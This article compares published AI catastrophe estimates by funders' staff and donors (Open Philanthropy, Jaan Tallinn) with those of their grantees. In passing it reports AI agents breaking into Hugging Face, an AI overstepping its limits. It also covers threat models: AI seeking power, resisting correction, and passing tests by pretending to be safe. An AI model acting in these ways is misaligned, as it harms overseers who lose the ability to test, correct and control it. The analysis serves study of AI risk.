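# AI risk estimates published by funders' staff as a benchmark for their grantees' claims

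## What is being compared, and why

AI risk estimates are probabilities that people put on artificial intelligence causing a catastrophe, or dates by which they expect AI to reach some very high level of ability. A small number of philanthropic funders pay for much of the work that aims to prevent such a catastrophe. Some of these funders' researchers, leaders and donors have published estimates, and so have people at the organisations they fund. Comparing the two sets shows whether grantees' public claims are near, far above or far below the views of the people who fund them. The comparison bears on a common suspicion that funding influences the field's estimates.

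A *funder figure* is a probability or date that a donor, or someone who worked for a grantmaker at the time, published as a personal view. A *grantee figure* is a probability or date from someone whose organisation had received money from that funder by the time of the statement. For example, Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, led it for many years and left in 2024, so an estimate he published in 2021 is a funder figure, but one he gives today is not.

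### The funders

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Their foundation, Good Ventures, holds the money and pays out the grants that Coefficient researches and recommends. Observer's *How A.I.'s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) put the foundation's assets at about $10 billion in November 2025 and the couple's giving to date at more than $5 billion. Only part of that giving has gone to AI. The largest share has gone to global health, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*.

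Coefficient began funding AI safety in 2015. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, has the best recent count of its spending, listing 226 AI safety grants worth about $400 million in 2025. That total covers only the grants Coefficient publishes, so the true figure is probably higher. In May 2026 a member of its staff wrote, in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, that Coefficient expected to move about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures that year. In July 2026 Coefficient committed up to $160 million to Resolution, a new nonprofit that studies how to align AI systems with human interests. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported a $36 million grant to Redwood Research, one of the outside groups OpenAI brought in after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

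Jaan Tallinn is a founding engineer of Skype and an early investor in the AI companies DeepMind and Anthropic. He gives partly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises grant rounds for him. Tallinn reports in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* that his donations paid for $51 million of grants in 2024, but he does not divide the sum by cause. SFF's rounds grew from $2.01 million at the end of 2019 to $19.86 million in 2024, plus a separate $4.1 million for hardware safeguards, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* puts the 2025 round at $34.33 million, including about $9.7 million in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if other donors give too. Most of the money goes to AI, but the 2025 list also includes $1.5 million for SecureDNA, a biosecurity project. Shapira told prospective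 applicants in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* that the planned total for 2026 is $20 million to $40 million.

Coefficient's published AI safety grants in 2025 were more than ten times SFF's round, and if both keep to their plans for 2026, the ratio will be between 25 and 50 to one. Among other funders, the bulletin lists Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, at $60 million for 2025 and the Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic at $30 million. Coefficient accounts for a little under three-quarters of the 2025 money in the bulletin's table, but that share is rough because many of the entries are best guesses and some money appears in two rows.

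The funders also make decisions differently, which affects whose estimate is the right benchmark. At Coefficient, staff choose the grantees. According to the bulletin, about 70 people there work on AI safety. They investigate applications, renew the grants of organisations that have done well, and increasingly create new grantees by finding a gap, recruiting a founder and helping the project start. Their views therefore matter to an applicant at least as much as those of Moskovitz and Tuna.

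SFF uses outside evaluators, whom it calls Recommenders, and twelve took part in 2025. For every application, each Recommender entered a function describing how much good a further dollar would do at each level of funding. Tallinn entered his own functions for how far to defer to each Recommender. The process combined the two sets of functions, and Tallinn could then adjust the result. Recommenders strongly influence who gets money, but Tallinn decides how much influence they have, so his published estimates are the natural benchmark for SFF's grantees.

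Many organisations receive money from both funders. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, took part in SFF's 2025 round, as did the training programme MATS, Palisade Research and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. A commenter on the May 2026 Coefficient post noted that almost all of these have had Coefficient money as well. A public statement from one of them may need checking against two benchmarks, which may differ.

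### What a p(doom) figure is

People in the field often give their estimate of the danger from AI as a "p(doom)", or probability of doom. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* defines it as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe or doomsday scenario, and adds that speakers differ over what counts. Some mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society that leaves most people alive.

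*Existential catastrophe* usually means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. *AI takeover* means AI systems gaining lasting control over humanity against its will, whether or not people die. A takeover could therefore be an existential catastrophe without causing extinction, and a person can consistently consider takeover more likely than extinction.

Speakers also often leave out the period their estimate covers. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports both remarks in the same discussion. Hubinger specified an event and a period, but Amodei specified neither precisely, so the two numbers don't show which man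 is more worried.

Some estimates of the chance of catastrophe are also conditional on something else happening first, usually someone building *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) by a given year. AGI is roughly AI that can do nearly all economically valuable work, but definitions vary, so each estimate has to be read with its own definition. Staff at Open Philanthropy have often preferred the term "transformative AI", which is defined by how much the technology changes the world. A person's *timeline* is their set of probabilities for when such a system will arrive, and people usually shorten it to the year by which they think arrival is 50% likely.

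No one can check a p(doom) figure the way they can check a weather forecaster's record. If a forecaster says "30% chance of rain" on a hundred days, we can check whether it rained on about thirty of them. With human extinction, there is at most one outcome to check, and nobody would be left to check it if extinction happened. Suppose one person gives a 1% chance of extinction by 2036 and another gives 10%. If people are still alive at the end of 2036, the first person will have given that outcome a probability of 0.99 and the second 0.90. The ratio is 1.1, which is hardly any evidence for the lower forecast.

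There is also no agreed method for producing the number. Some authors multiply probabilities along a chain of steps, others extrapolate trends, and many rely on intuition alone. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks and has given an estimate of 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who offers such a probability is reporting a "gut feeling". According to Axios, people inside the AI companies can say 10% to mean that they are extremely uncertain. The difference between one person's 10% and another's 15% therefore means little.

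These numbers are still worth comparing. They are public, and they influence what people fund and what they tell governments. Social and financial pressure could also affect them, and nobody can check them against the facts to find out.

### Three expectations

If alarm attracts money, grantees should give higher risk estimates than their funders' staff do. A project's benefit to a funder is *p* × *r*, where *p* is the probability of catastrophe and *r* is the fraction of that probability the project would remove. A grantee who persuades the funder to double *p* therefore doubles the apparent value of the work. Coefficient Giving (2025) lists importance, neglectedness and tractability as its three tests for choosing a cause, and a larger risk is a more important one. People outside the field find it easy to believe that alarm attracts money. Many readers took Hubinger's statement for "fear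 marketing" on behalf of Anthropic, weeks before the company was due to sell shares to the public. That case shows the suspicion is common, but it concerns a company and its investors, so it is weak evidence about charities and their donors.

Even on this account, a higher risk estimate could help a grantee raise money only up to a point. An organisation that calls catastrophe almost certain also implies that its own work will probably fail, which makes *r* small. A grantee that cared only about money would choose a number that is frightening but leaves room for its work to succeed.

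A funder with a settled view of the risk may favour applicants who share it, because it finds them easier to trust and regards those with much higher numbers as careless. Funders may also prefer sober estimates if they want grantees whom officials and mainstream scientists will take seriously. Either way, grantees' figures should cluster near those of their funders. This could happen through *selection*, in which the funder picks people who already agree with it and nobody changes their mind. It could also happen through *funder influence*, in which grantees change what they believe, or what they are willing to say, because of who pays them. Selection could easily happen when Coefficient recruits founders for new projects, since its staff choose the person before the organisation exists.

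Incentives may matter little. Researchers would then report what they think the evidence shows, and their estimates would depend on their arguments, technical background and definitions. Some grantees would give higher estimates than their funder and some lower, with no consistent lean. But people who read the same papers and talk to the same colleagues may well reach similar numbers honestly, so similar estimates are weaker evidence of financial pressure than they seem.

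If grantees as a group gave much lower risk estimates than their funders, that would be surprising on both the alarm account and the agreement account. The most likely explanation would be that the grantees had another audience in mind, such as ministers or journalists, and that a high estimate would harm their organisation's standing with that audience.

### A benchmark of agreement

A funder's figure is evidence of what the funder believes, which is the information needed for questions about incentives. If a grantee puts the risk at 50% and its funder puts it at 10%, the grantee is evidently not repeating the funder's opinion. The comparison doesn't show which of them is closer to the truth, and controlling a budget doesn't make the funder right. Coefficient's staff have private information about grantees and the results of past grants, which helps them judge organisations but gives them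 no comparable insight into whether AI will escape human control.

A funder also doesn't have a single view of AI risk. When Open Philanthropy published a list of its staff's main writings on AI in October 2024, it warned that it had no "institutional view" on the subject and that its programme staff and grantees often disagreed. Each estimate therefore represents the view of the person who gave it. Where several people at one funder have published estimates, the benchmark is a range, and a grantee whose estimate falls within that range agrees with someone at the funder.

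Funders also have their own interests. Tallinn is one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, according to Shapira. Moskovitz invested in the company in 2021, and early in 2025 he and Tuna moved the stake, worth an estimated $500 million that November, into a nonprofit vehicle. Tuna told Forbes India that one aim was to dispel any perception of a conflict of interest. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that both men's wealth remains heavily exposed to the AI industry. It is unclear which way this would push their estimates. A shareholder has a reason to play down the danger, while someone who has spent a decade and a large fortune addressing it has a reason to keep believing in it. Both pressures may be weak, but they are enough to rule out treating the funder as neutral. If funders and grantees make the same mistake, their estimates could match and the comparison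 would not reveal it.

### The steps

The comparison runs in this order:

1. Collect the funder figures, and record for each one the speaker's role at the time, the date, the event, the period and any condition.
2. Collect the grantee figures in the same way, and confirm that the funder's money had reached the speaker's organisation by the date of the statement.
3. Convert each pair to the same event, period and condition. Where that would take too much guesswork, leave the pair unconverted and say so.
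4. Measure the gap on a scale that works for small probabilities as well as large ones, since a move from 1% to 10% is a much bigger change of opinion than a move from 41% to 50%.
5. Interpret the gap by asking which of the three expectations it fits, and what else could have produced it.

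## Open Philanthropy staff's estimates of catastrophe

Open Philanthropy's most detailed public estimate of the danger from AI comes from Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was on its staff from 2019 to 2025. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he put the probability that power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%. A year later he raised it to more than 10%. In 2023 a panel of his colleagues put the probability of a similar event between about 5% and about 50%, assuming someone builds AGI by 2070.

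Carlsmith belonged to a team that investigated and wrote down the beliefs behind Open Philanthropy's choice of causes. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he recalls that the team wanted to explain its reasoning so that a thoughtful outsider who didn't trust the staff could follow it and say where it went wrong. One model was GiveWell, a charity evaluator that publishes its calculations of how much good a donation does. The team summed up its hypotheses as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad", and Carlsmith's report deals with the last. He recalls that the team's research directly informed practical work, which is a good reason to use it as a benchmark for grantees' claims.

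### Carlsmith's six premises

The report is about what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which have advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans using a model of the world that is accurate enough to show what gaining power over people would achieve. Carlsmith worries that a capable planner will tend to seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Unlike nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread, an AI system with the wrong goals might actively resist the people trying to correct it.

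Carlsmith takes his definition of existential catastrophe from the philosopher Toby Ord, and it is close to the usual one. He chose 2070 as the deadline because he and many of his readers can expect to live to see whether he was right. His argument has six premises, and each probability after the first assumes all the earlier premises are true.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product |
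|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
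| 6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 65% for the arrival of APS systems is Carlsmith's own forecast, which draws on other Open Philanthropy research and expert opinion. He doesn't defend it in the report and invites readers to substitute their own. He thinks strong incentives to build them are likely because planning and an understanding of the wider world would help with many of the jobs people want AI to do. He leaves a 20% chance that narrower, specialised programs will do those jobs instead.

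Carlsmith is much less sure that safe systems will be harder to build than dangerous ones that look safe enough to use, and gives this a 40% probability. He expects it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances. But developers may only need one that behaves well in the circumstances it will meet, and they can limit its abilities, monitor it and train it heavily against any power-seeking they can observe. He also expects testing to expose many faults, and the threat of lawsuits, regulation and public anger to discourage companies from releasing systems they don't trust. A system could pass the tests by pretending to be safe, but only if it cared about its own release and nobody noticed the deception. But developers may misjudge a very profitable system, or release one they know is risky because a competitor will do so anyway.

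If dangerous systems are tempting to use, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that some will do over $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. One of his main reasons for doubt is that smaller accidents would probably come first and prompt a response. If the damage does occur, he estimates a 40% chance that it grows into a permanent loss of human power. People would be trying hard to stop it by then, but careful developers would be at a disadvantage if safety made their systems less capable or more expensive, and some systems might behave well for a long time until seizing power looked worthwhile.

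The 95% for the last premise allows for AI systems creating a good future without human control. Carlsmith admits that he hasn't thought about this number very much. Without the last premise, the product is 5.4%, which is his implied probability of AI takeover by this route, so he considers takeover and existential catastrophe almost equally likely.

The 5% covers less than most p(doom) figures. It leaves out catastrophes after 2070 and those in which people use AI to seize power for themselves. Carlsmith calls it a lower bound even for power-seeking AI, because a catastrophe could still happen if one of the premises were false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

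Carlsmith also warns readers not to take the number too seriously. When he put low and high values into the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. The estimate is the product of six uncertain numbers, so it is very sensitive to changes in them. A reader who raised the two 40% figures to 60% but agreed with him on everything else would get 11.6%.

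Splitting an argument into many steps can also lower the final estimate, because people hesitate to give any single step a very high probability. Carlsmith checked for this by rewriting the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. He thought the check was weak because he was already used to the longer version. In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah assigned his own probabilities to the six premises and got 3% to 4%.

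In *Should Open Philanthropy build detailed quantitative models which estimate global catastrophic risk?* (2024), an Effective Altruism Forum user instead complained that Open Philanthropy had spent $828 million, in 2022 dollars, on global catastrophic risks without publishing such a model, though the user thought it might have some for internal use. Carlsmith had guessed his probabilities directly rather than calculating them with a detailed model. The complaint matters less for a benchmark, which only has to record what someone at the funder believed.

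Carlsmith also recognized that selection might have affected his estimate. He talked about AI risk mostly with friends and colleagues who already worried about it, and he had chosen to work on existential risk at Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky and other colleagues commented on earlier stages of the project, as did outside researchers such as Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky. He formed his view in conversation with the wider field, so it isn't an independent check on the field's estimates.

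### The revision to more than 10%

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report saying that his estimate had risen to above 10%. The note contains no new values for the premises.

Expecting AI to arrive sooner can't explain the change by itself. Even if Carlsmith raised his probability of APS systems by 2070 from 65% to 100%, multiplying it by his probabilities for the other five premises would give only 7.9%. To get above 10%, he must also have become more pessimistic about at least one of the later steps, or about scenarios outside the six premises.

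Carlsmith explained in a May 2023 essay why he had come to think 5% was too low. His original numbers implied that humanity had about a 92% chance of avoiding catastrophe if APS systems arrived. But when he imagined actually facing a machine better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be more frightened than those odds warranted. He concluded that he had given the danger too little weight because it had seemed abstract to him when he wrote the report.

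Carlsmith connected this with the rule that a person's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. If it is *p* today, and they think there is a chance *q* that it will one day be *x* times as large, then *p* must be at least *q* × *xp*, so *q* can be at most 1/*x*. By this rule, when Carlsmith was at 5% in April 2021, he could give at most a 50% chance to evidence ever raising his estimate to 10%. Thirteen months later, his estimate was above 10%. That doesn't prove he had made a mistake, since things with a 50% chance happen half the time, but he thinks he had.

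Some increase would have been reasonable. Carlsmith borrows an example from the AI researcher Katja Grace, in which someone in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill them, so their risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, they will pass a sign saying so. If they don't see the sign, the risk rises to 10%. Similarly, someone who held Carlsmith's 2021 views should have raised their estimate from 5% to about 8% as it became clear that APS systems were coming. To go much higher, they would need a reason to think those systems were more dangerous than they had first believed.

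Fear can distort people's estimates of a danger when it is close. Carlsmith gives the example of someone with a phobia of flying, who knows they will overestimate the chance of a crash once they are on the plane and shouldn't adopt that estimate in advance. With AI he trusts his future self more, because he will have seen more evidence by then, but he calls this a judgement call. He says he realised fairly soon after publishing his 5% estimate that it was too low, by thinking about what it implied. A grantee whose estimate is double Carlsmith's 2021 figure is no further from that figure than Carlsmith was a year later.

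### The 2023 panel

*Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) invited essays that might change Open Philanthropy's views on AI. One of the contest's two questions asked how likely humanity is to suffer an "existential catastrophe due to loss of control over an AGI system" if someone develops AGI by 2070. A panel of employees judged the entries, and Open Philanthropy (2023) reported that the panelists' own answers to this question ranged from about 5% to about 50%.

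The organisers used "AGI" to mean something like AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks, at roughly human cost or less. They called the concept hard to define and accepted essays about related ideas, such as human-level AI. The phrase "loss of control" excludes a catastrophe in which people deliberately use obedient AI systems to do harm. Open Philanthropy's researchers also took that danger seriously. While working there, Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden began a study of how a small group might use AI to stage a coup. A panelist's estimate of the total risk of AI catastrophe could therefore be higher than their contest answer.

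The question sets a deadline for AGI but none for the catastrophe. Someone who expected AGI in 2065 and a loss of control in 2090 would include that loss in their estimate. Carlsmith's 2070 deadline also applies to the catastrophe.

Carlsmith's estimates can still be roughly compared with the panel's. His 2021 numbers imply a risk of about 8% if APS systems arrive by 2070, which is near the bottom of the panel's range. His 2022 estimate implies a risk, on the same condition, of more than 15% if he still put the chance of their arrival at 65%, and more than 10% whatever chance he gave it. His revised view would have been an ordinary one on the panel, though readers who know only the 2021 report may think his estimate is low.

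Open Philanthropy kept the panelists anonymous so that entrants wouldn't write for any one person's beliefs. The panelists came from both its Longtermism team and its Global Health & Wellbeing team, so some may have worked mainly on subjects other than AI. Open Philanthropy didn't break the answers down by team, so readers can't tell whether the low ones came from the health staff and the high ones from the AI staff. It also didn't give the number of panelists or a median, so the range could reflect an even spread or one person at 50% and everyone else near 5%.

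Open Philanthropy said that its published work on AI "broadly represents" the panel's views. It defined that work as the research on its website and material by Carlsmith, Karnofsky, Davidson and Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on AI research and strategy since 2018. The panel's highest answer was ten times its lowest, so the published work could represent the panel only if it contained a lot of disagreement.

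### Other senior staff

Cotra made the most alarming of these claims, but it depends on a strong condition. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, she argued in 2022 that AI takeover is more likely than not if companies race to train the most powerful systems they can, using what she considers the most straightforward method. Her essay, whose title begins "Without specific countermeasures", describes what would probably happen in their absence. Readers can't derive an overall probability of takeover from this claim without knowing how likely she thought companies were to behave that way.

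The overall probability of takeover depends heavily on the missing number, the chance that companies race ahead in this way. For illustration, if the chance of takeover is 60% when they race ahead and 10% when they don't, a 40% chance of racing ahead gives an overall probability of 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10%, or 30%. A 10% chance of racing ahead gives 15%. Quoting Cotra's essay as a p(doom) above 50% leaves out the condition that companies race ahead.

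Karnofsky's best-known essays on AI are mainly about how a catastrophe could happen and what might prevent it. The possible remedies include tools for reading an AI system's aims directly, limits on what systems can do, and AI systems that check one another. Davidson's main reports are about the speed of change. In one he estimates how long AI would take to go from automating 20% of cognitive tasks to automating all of them, and in another he asks whether it could make rich economies grow ten times as fast as they do now. Someone could accept all of this and still put the risk of catastrophe at either 5% or 50%, so these arguments don't show whether either man's estimate would fall within the panel's range. Alexander Berger, another of the organisation's leaders, commented on Carlsmith's project, but that doesn't show he agreed with the result.

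### Who has left

All four of the people whose work Open Philanthropy named as representative in 2023 have since left.

Karnofsky was the first to leave. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity whose biggest supporter was Open Philanthropy, told its podcast listeners that he had begun a leave of absence in March 2023 to explore working directly on AI safety. It also disclosed that he is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic. Open Philanthropy says he stopped helping to run the organisation in July 2023. He left in 2024 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, and was working at Anthropic by the time 80,000 Hours interviewed him for *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*.

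Davidson moved to Forethought, a research organisation, in early 2025, and Finnveden moved to Redwood Research that summer. Cotra led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking in technical AI safety in 2024 and was still a senior advisor there when Robert Wiblin interviewed her for 80,000 Hours on 20 October 2025. She had joined METR by the time he published a summary of the interview.

Carlsmith left on 31 October 2025 to help Anthropic design the character of its AI model, Claude. In a post three days later, he wrote that the technology being built by companies like Anthropic has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future, but he gave no deadline. He added that a year spent working out the most promising plan for controlling superintelligent AI had made him more pessimistic. Because he had already left, this isn't strictly an estimate from a funder's staff, but it is the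 best guide to what he thought at the end of his time there. It is consistent with his 2022 estimate of "more than 10%", though both phrases are too vague to show whether his estimate rose in between.

These moves complicate the comparison with grantees. Redwood has received money from Coefficient, and METR from SFF, so Finnveden and Cotra have moved from a funder to organisations partly funded by grants. If either now gives an estimate close to the old Open Philanthropy range, that is weak evidence of funder influence, because they may have held the same view when they worked for the funder. Statements that Karnofsky and Carlsmith make at Anthropic come from neither funders' staff nor grantees.

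The departures also make the benchmark less current. The panel's range dates from March 2023, and because the panelists were anonymous, outsiders can't tell how many of them still work at Coefficient. Coefficient keeps the contest announcement on its website with a note that some of the content may be outdated, but it hasn't added a newer range to the page. In 2024 Open Philanthropy advised readers to prioritize its more recent work and said that some of its writing from before 2023 didn't reflect the latest developments in AI. Carlsmith's 5% estimate and his revision are both from before 2023. The panel's answers are better evidence of staff opinion in 2023 than of the current views of Coefficient's roughly 70 AI safety staff.

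### Why the benchmark is a range

A single average of the panel's answers can be a poor benchmark, because it may match nobody's view and it depends on the type of average used. The ordinary average of 5% and 50% is 27.5%, which is 1.7 times the geometric mean of about 16%. The geometric mean treats a doubling as the same size of change wherever it starts.

Using one staff member's estimate instead would be no better, because Carlsmith wrote that his views were his own and Open Philanthropy has denied having an institutional view. An organisation can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on AI safety without its staff agreeing on the size of the risk, because a 5% chance of losing humanity's future may justify the spending as much as a 50% chance does.

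A range this wide is a weak test of a grantee's claim. Hinton's 10% to 20% and Amodei's 25% would both fall inside it, if they were answers to the panel's question. The range can identify only grantees whose estimates are far from those of everyone on the panel, such as 1% or 90%.

| Source | Date | Event | Deadline | Condition | Figure | Where they are now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | April 2021 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | None | About 5% | Anthropic |
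| Carlsmith, revised | May 2022 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | None | More than 10% | Anthropic |
| Cotra, as summarised by Open Philanthropy | 2022 | AI takeover | None given | Companies race ahead by the most straightforward method | More likely than not | METR |
| Open Philanthropy panel | March 2023 | Existential catastrophe through loss of control over AGI | None given | AGI by 2070 | About 5% to about 50% | Unknown |
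| Carlsmith, three days after leaving | November 2025 | AI destroys humanity's entire future | None given | None | "Double-digit" | Anthropic |

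## Estimates by Jaan Tallinn and other donors

Jaan Tallinn has publicly estimated the risk from AI at least three times. One estimate covered this century, another covered a single large increase in the computing power used to train AI, and the latest assumed he had stopped working on the problem. None is an annual risk, and they don't form a trend because each measures something different.

### A range for this century

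Tallinn's estimate of a 33% to 50% chance of an existential catastrophe this century is the only one of the three with a deadline. It comes from a database of risk estimates that Michael Aird created in connection with his work at Convergence Analysis, a research group. The notes on Tallinn's entry survive in *xrisk questions*, a data file copied from the database.

Tallinn gave the figure in an interview about AI. He said he wasn't very confident in it, though he was fairly confident that the risk was in double digits. He then called 33% and 50% "two obvious Schelling points" and guessed that his estimate lay somewhere between them. A Schelling point is a choice people settle on because it stands out, so Tallinn was picking familiar fractions.

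It is unclear whether Tallinn meant catastrophes of every kind or only those from AI. The entry's label includes "maybe just from AI?", and according to the notes he seemed to be thinking mainly of extinction. In the same database, Toby Ord puts total existential risk by 2120 at about one in six and the part from unaligned AI at about one in ten. Tallinn's range is two to three times Ord's total if it covers everything, and three to five times Ord's AI figure if it covers only AI.

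The figure is also old. Aird probably added it to the database between 20 May 2020, the date of a copy with no entry for Tallinn (Aird, 2020), and 1 May 2023, when he last updated the original. The interview could be older than the entry.

The data file also mistakenly records the midpoint of Tallinn's range as a probability of 41.5 instead of 0.415, which makes the probability that humanity avoids catastrophe −40.5. Anyone reusing the entry should use the range Tallinn gave instead of the midpoint.

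### A risk for each generation of models

On the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, in the episode *Pausing the AI Revolution?* (2023), host Nathan Labenz asked Tallinn for the odds of a serious catastrophe within two, five or ten years. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit Tallinn co-founded, had recently called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Tallinn instead estimated the risk per generation, giving a 1% to 50% chance of a "life ending disaster" each time developers increased the computing power in their largest training runs tenfold. He thought these increases were happening every 6 to 18 months.

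He used the geometric mean of his range, about 7%, as his single estimate. He thought developers could probably manage five or six more tenfold increases, and that by then humanity would be "more likely dead than not". But a 7% risk taken five or six times compounds to only 30% to 35%. His conclusion would need a risk of about 11% to 13% each time, which is well within his range but higher than his single estimate.

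Labenz asked whether humanity had just survived a 7% risk in training GPT-4. Tallinn admitted that in hindsight he wanted to say no, but he thought it would have been unreasonable to put the risk below 1% given what he knew beforehand.

Tallinn gave the same range for every developer. He found a much stronger safety culture at Anthropic than at DeepMind or OpenAI, but he thought such differences mattered less than the size of the risk they were all taking. At the time he was an investor in Anthropic and an observer on its board. His shares may have given him a reason to play down the danger, but his range still went as high as 50%.

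Stating the risk per generation of models suits the policy Tallinn was defending, since a pause would postpone these training runs. Such a figure is harder to use as a benchmark, because a grantee who gives a figure for 2100 also assumes some number of further generations, usually without stating it.

Tallinn also said that his views came from the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the research organisation MIRI, which he read near the end of his time at Skype. The two met in 2009, and Tallinn looked for flaws in Yudkowsky's argument and found none. He then gave Yudkowsky's group some money. If Tallinn and the people at MIRI agree about the danger, one likely reason is that Yudkowsky persuaded Tallinn before Tallinn became a donor.

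### Priorities without probabilities

The notes to Manifold's *Jaan Tallinn*, a 2024 podcast interview, link to a page of his top priorities for reducing the risk of extinction from AI. They included legal liability for AI companies, labelling rules, committees with veto power, certification of data centres, speed limits on AI development and a global off-switch. A critic who reviewed them in *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*, an online discussion of Anthropic's early backers, thought they would put little real pressure on the companies. Tallinn replied that the page was more than a year old and badly needed an update.

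Applicants can see from these priorities what kind of work Tallinn wants done. They can infer little about how likely he thinks a catastrophe is, since someone could want all six measures whether they put the risk at 5% or 80%.

### Declining to give a number in 2026

By late April 2026, when he recorded Manifold's *AI Billionaire on Existential Risk*, Tallinn was avoiding an explicit p(doom). He said he didn't want to commit to a number because it could become a self-fulfilling prophecy or sabotage his own efforts to lower the risk. He did say that if he stopped dealing with AI risk completely and spent his time dancing, his hobby, "we are probably like 80, 80% doomed or something".

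Quoting this as a p(doom) of 80% leaves out the condition. Tallinn's unconditional estimate should be lower by however much he thinks his own work reduces the risk. An unconditional estimate of 50%, for example, would mean he thinks his work removes 30 percentage points of risk, which is a lot for one person, even one with his wealth.

Ord's main estimate of total existential risk is one in six, but he puts it at about one in three if humanity carries on mostly ignoring the risk, so he expects the world's response to halve it. If Tallinn thinks effort helps about as much as Ord does, his own contribution, as only part of that response, should cut the 80% by less than half, and his real estimate would be above 40%. But he was speaking off the cuff and said "or something", so the remark can't support much inference.

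He also didn't say which event he meant or over what period. Elsewhere in the Manifold interview he described the future he fears, in which AI can build its own infrastructure and improve itself without human help. The economy would gradually turn to serving AI, data centres would outbid farms for land, and people might starve. He expects advanced AI in "years, not decades". "Doomed" therefore probably means extinction, perhaps within a few decades, but this is an interpretation of the whole interview, since Tallinn didn't define the word.

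Tallinn's worry about AI risk seems to come more from argument than from fear. He said that his intuition is "clueless" about the risk and that he doesn't lose sleep over it, but that when he reasons deliberately, he thinks humanity is in a horrible predicament. Some of his friends want him to train his intuition to be more alarmed. Carlsmith, by contrast, raised his estimate partly by imagining his own fear.

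### How Tallinn's money reaches grantees

The Survival and Flourishing Fund combines Tallinn's judgement with the valuations of its outside Recommenders, so even a precise risk estimate from him wouldn't represent the views of everyone who decides on his grants.

Suppose one Recommender thinks the first $100,000 given to a research group would pay for a vital hire and do ten units of good per thousand dollars, but any further money would do only two. She thinks a training programme would do six units per thousand dollars at any level of funding. If the process used only her valuations, the first $100,000 would go to the research group and any money after that to the training programme. In practice, the other Recommenders' valuations would also count.

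In the discussion of Anthropic's backers, Tallinn pointed out that this method leaves no hard cutoff between successful and unsuccessful applicants. A Recommender who is unimpressed by an organisation will usually lower its grant without vetoing it. An organisation can therefore get Tallinn's money even if he, or several of the Recommenders, would reject its view of the risk.

Readers can't infer the Recommenders' risk estimates from the valuations either. One Recommender might put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and think a project would remove a fiftieth of that risk. Another might put the chance at 50% and think the same project would remove a 250th. Both would expect the project to lower the risk by 0.2 percentage points, so they could submit identical valuations despite risk estimates that differ by a factor of five.

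Tallinn added that about half of his giving doesn't appear on the fund's page. A list of his grantees based only on the page will therefore miss some organisations, and a grantee on the list may have received more of his money, or received it earlier, than the page shows. He also said that how much he can give depends on cryptocurrency prices and on how much of his wealth he can turn into cash, so a smaller grant in a given year may not reflect his opinion of the grantee.

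### Musk, Buterin and Moskovitz

Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for AI safety research in 2015. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin gave it cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars in 2021. In 2024 Musk said he probably agreed with Geoffrey Hinton that there is a 10% or 20% chance of AI ending humanity. Buterin has put his p(doom) at about 10%.

The campaign group PauseAI includes both men in its *List of p(doom) values*, which is ordered from most to least worried. They appear on either side of the average answer from machine learning researchers in 2023, so neither is unusually worried for the field. But PauseAI counts several outcomes as doom, including AI takeover, social collapse after a cyberattack and a new biological weapon that kills a large part of the population. It also warns that people often don't say what period their estimates cover.

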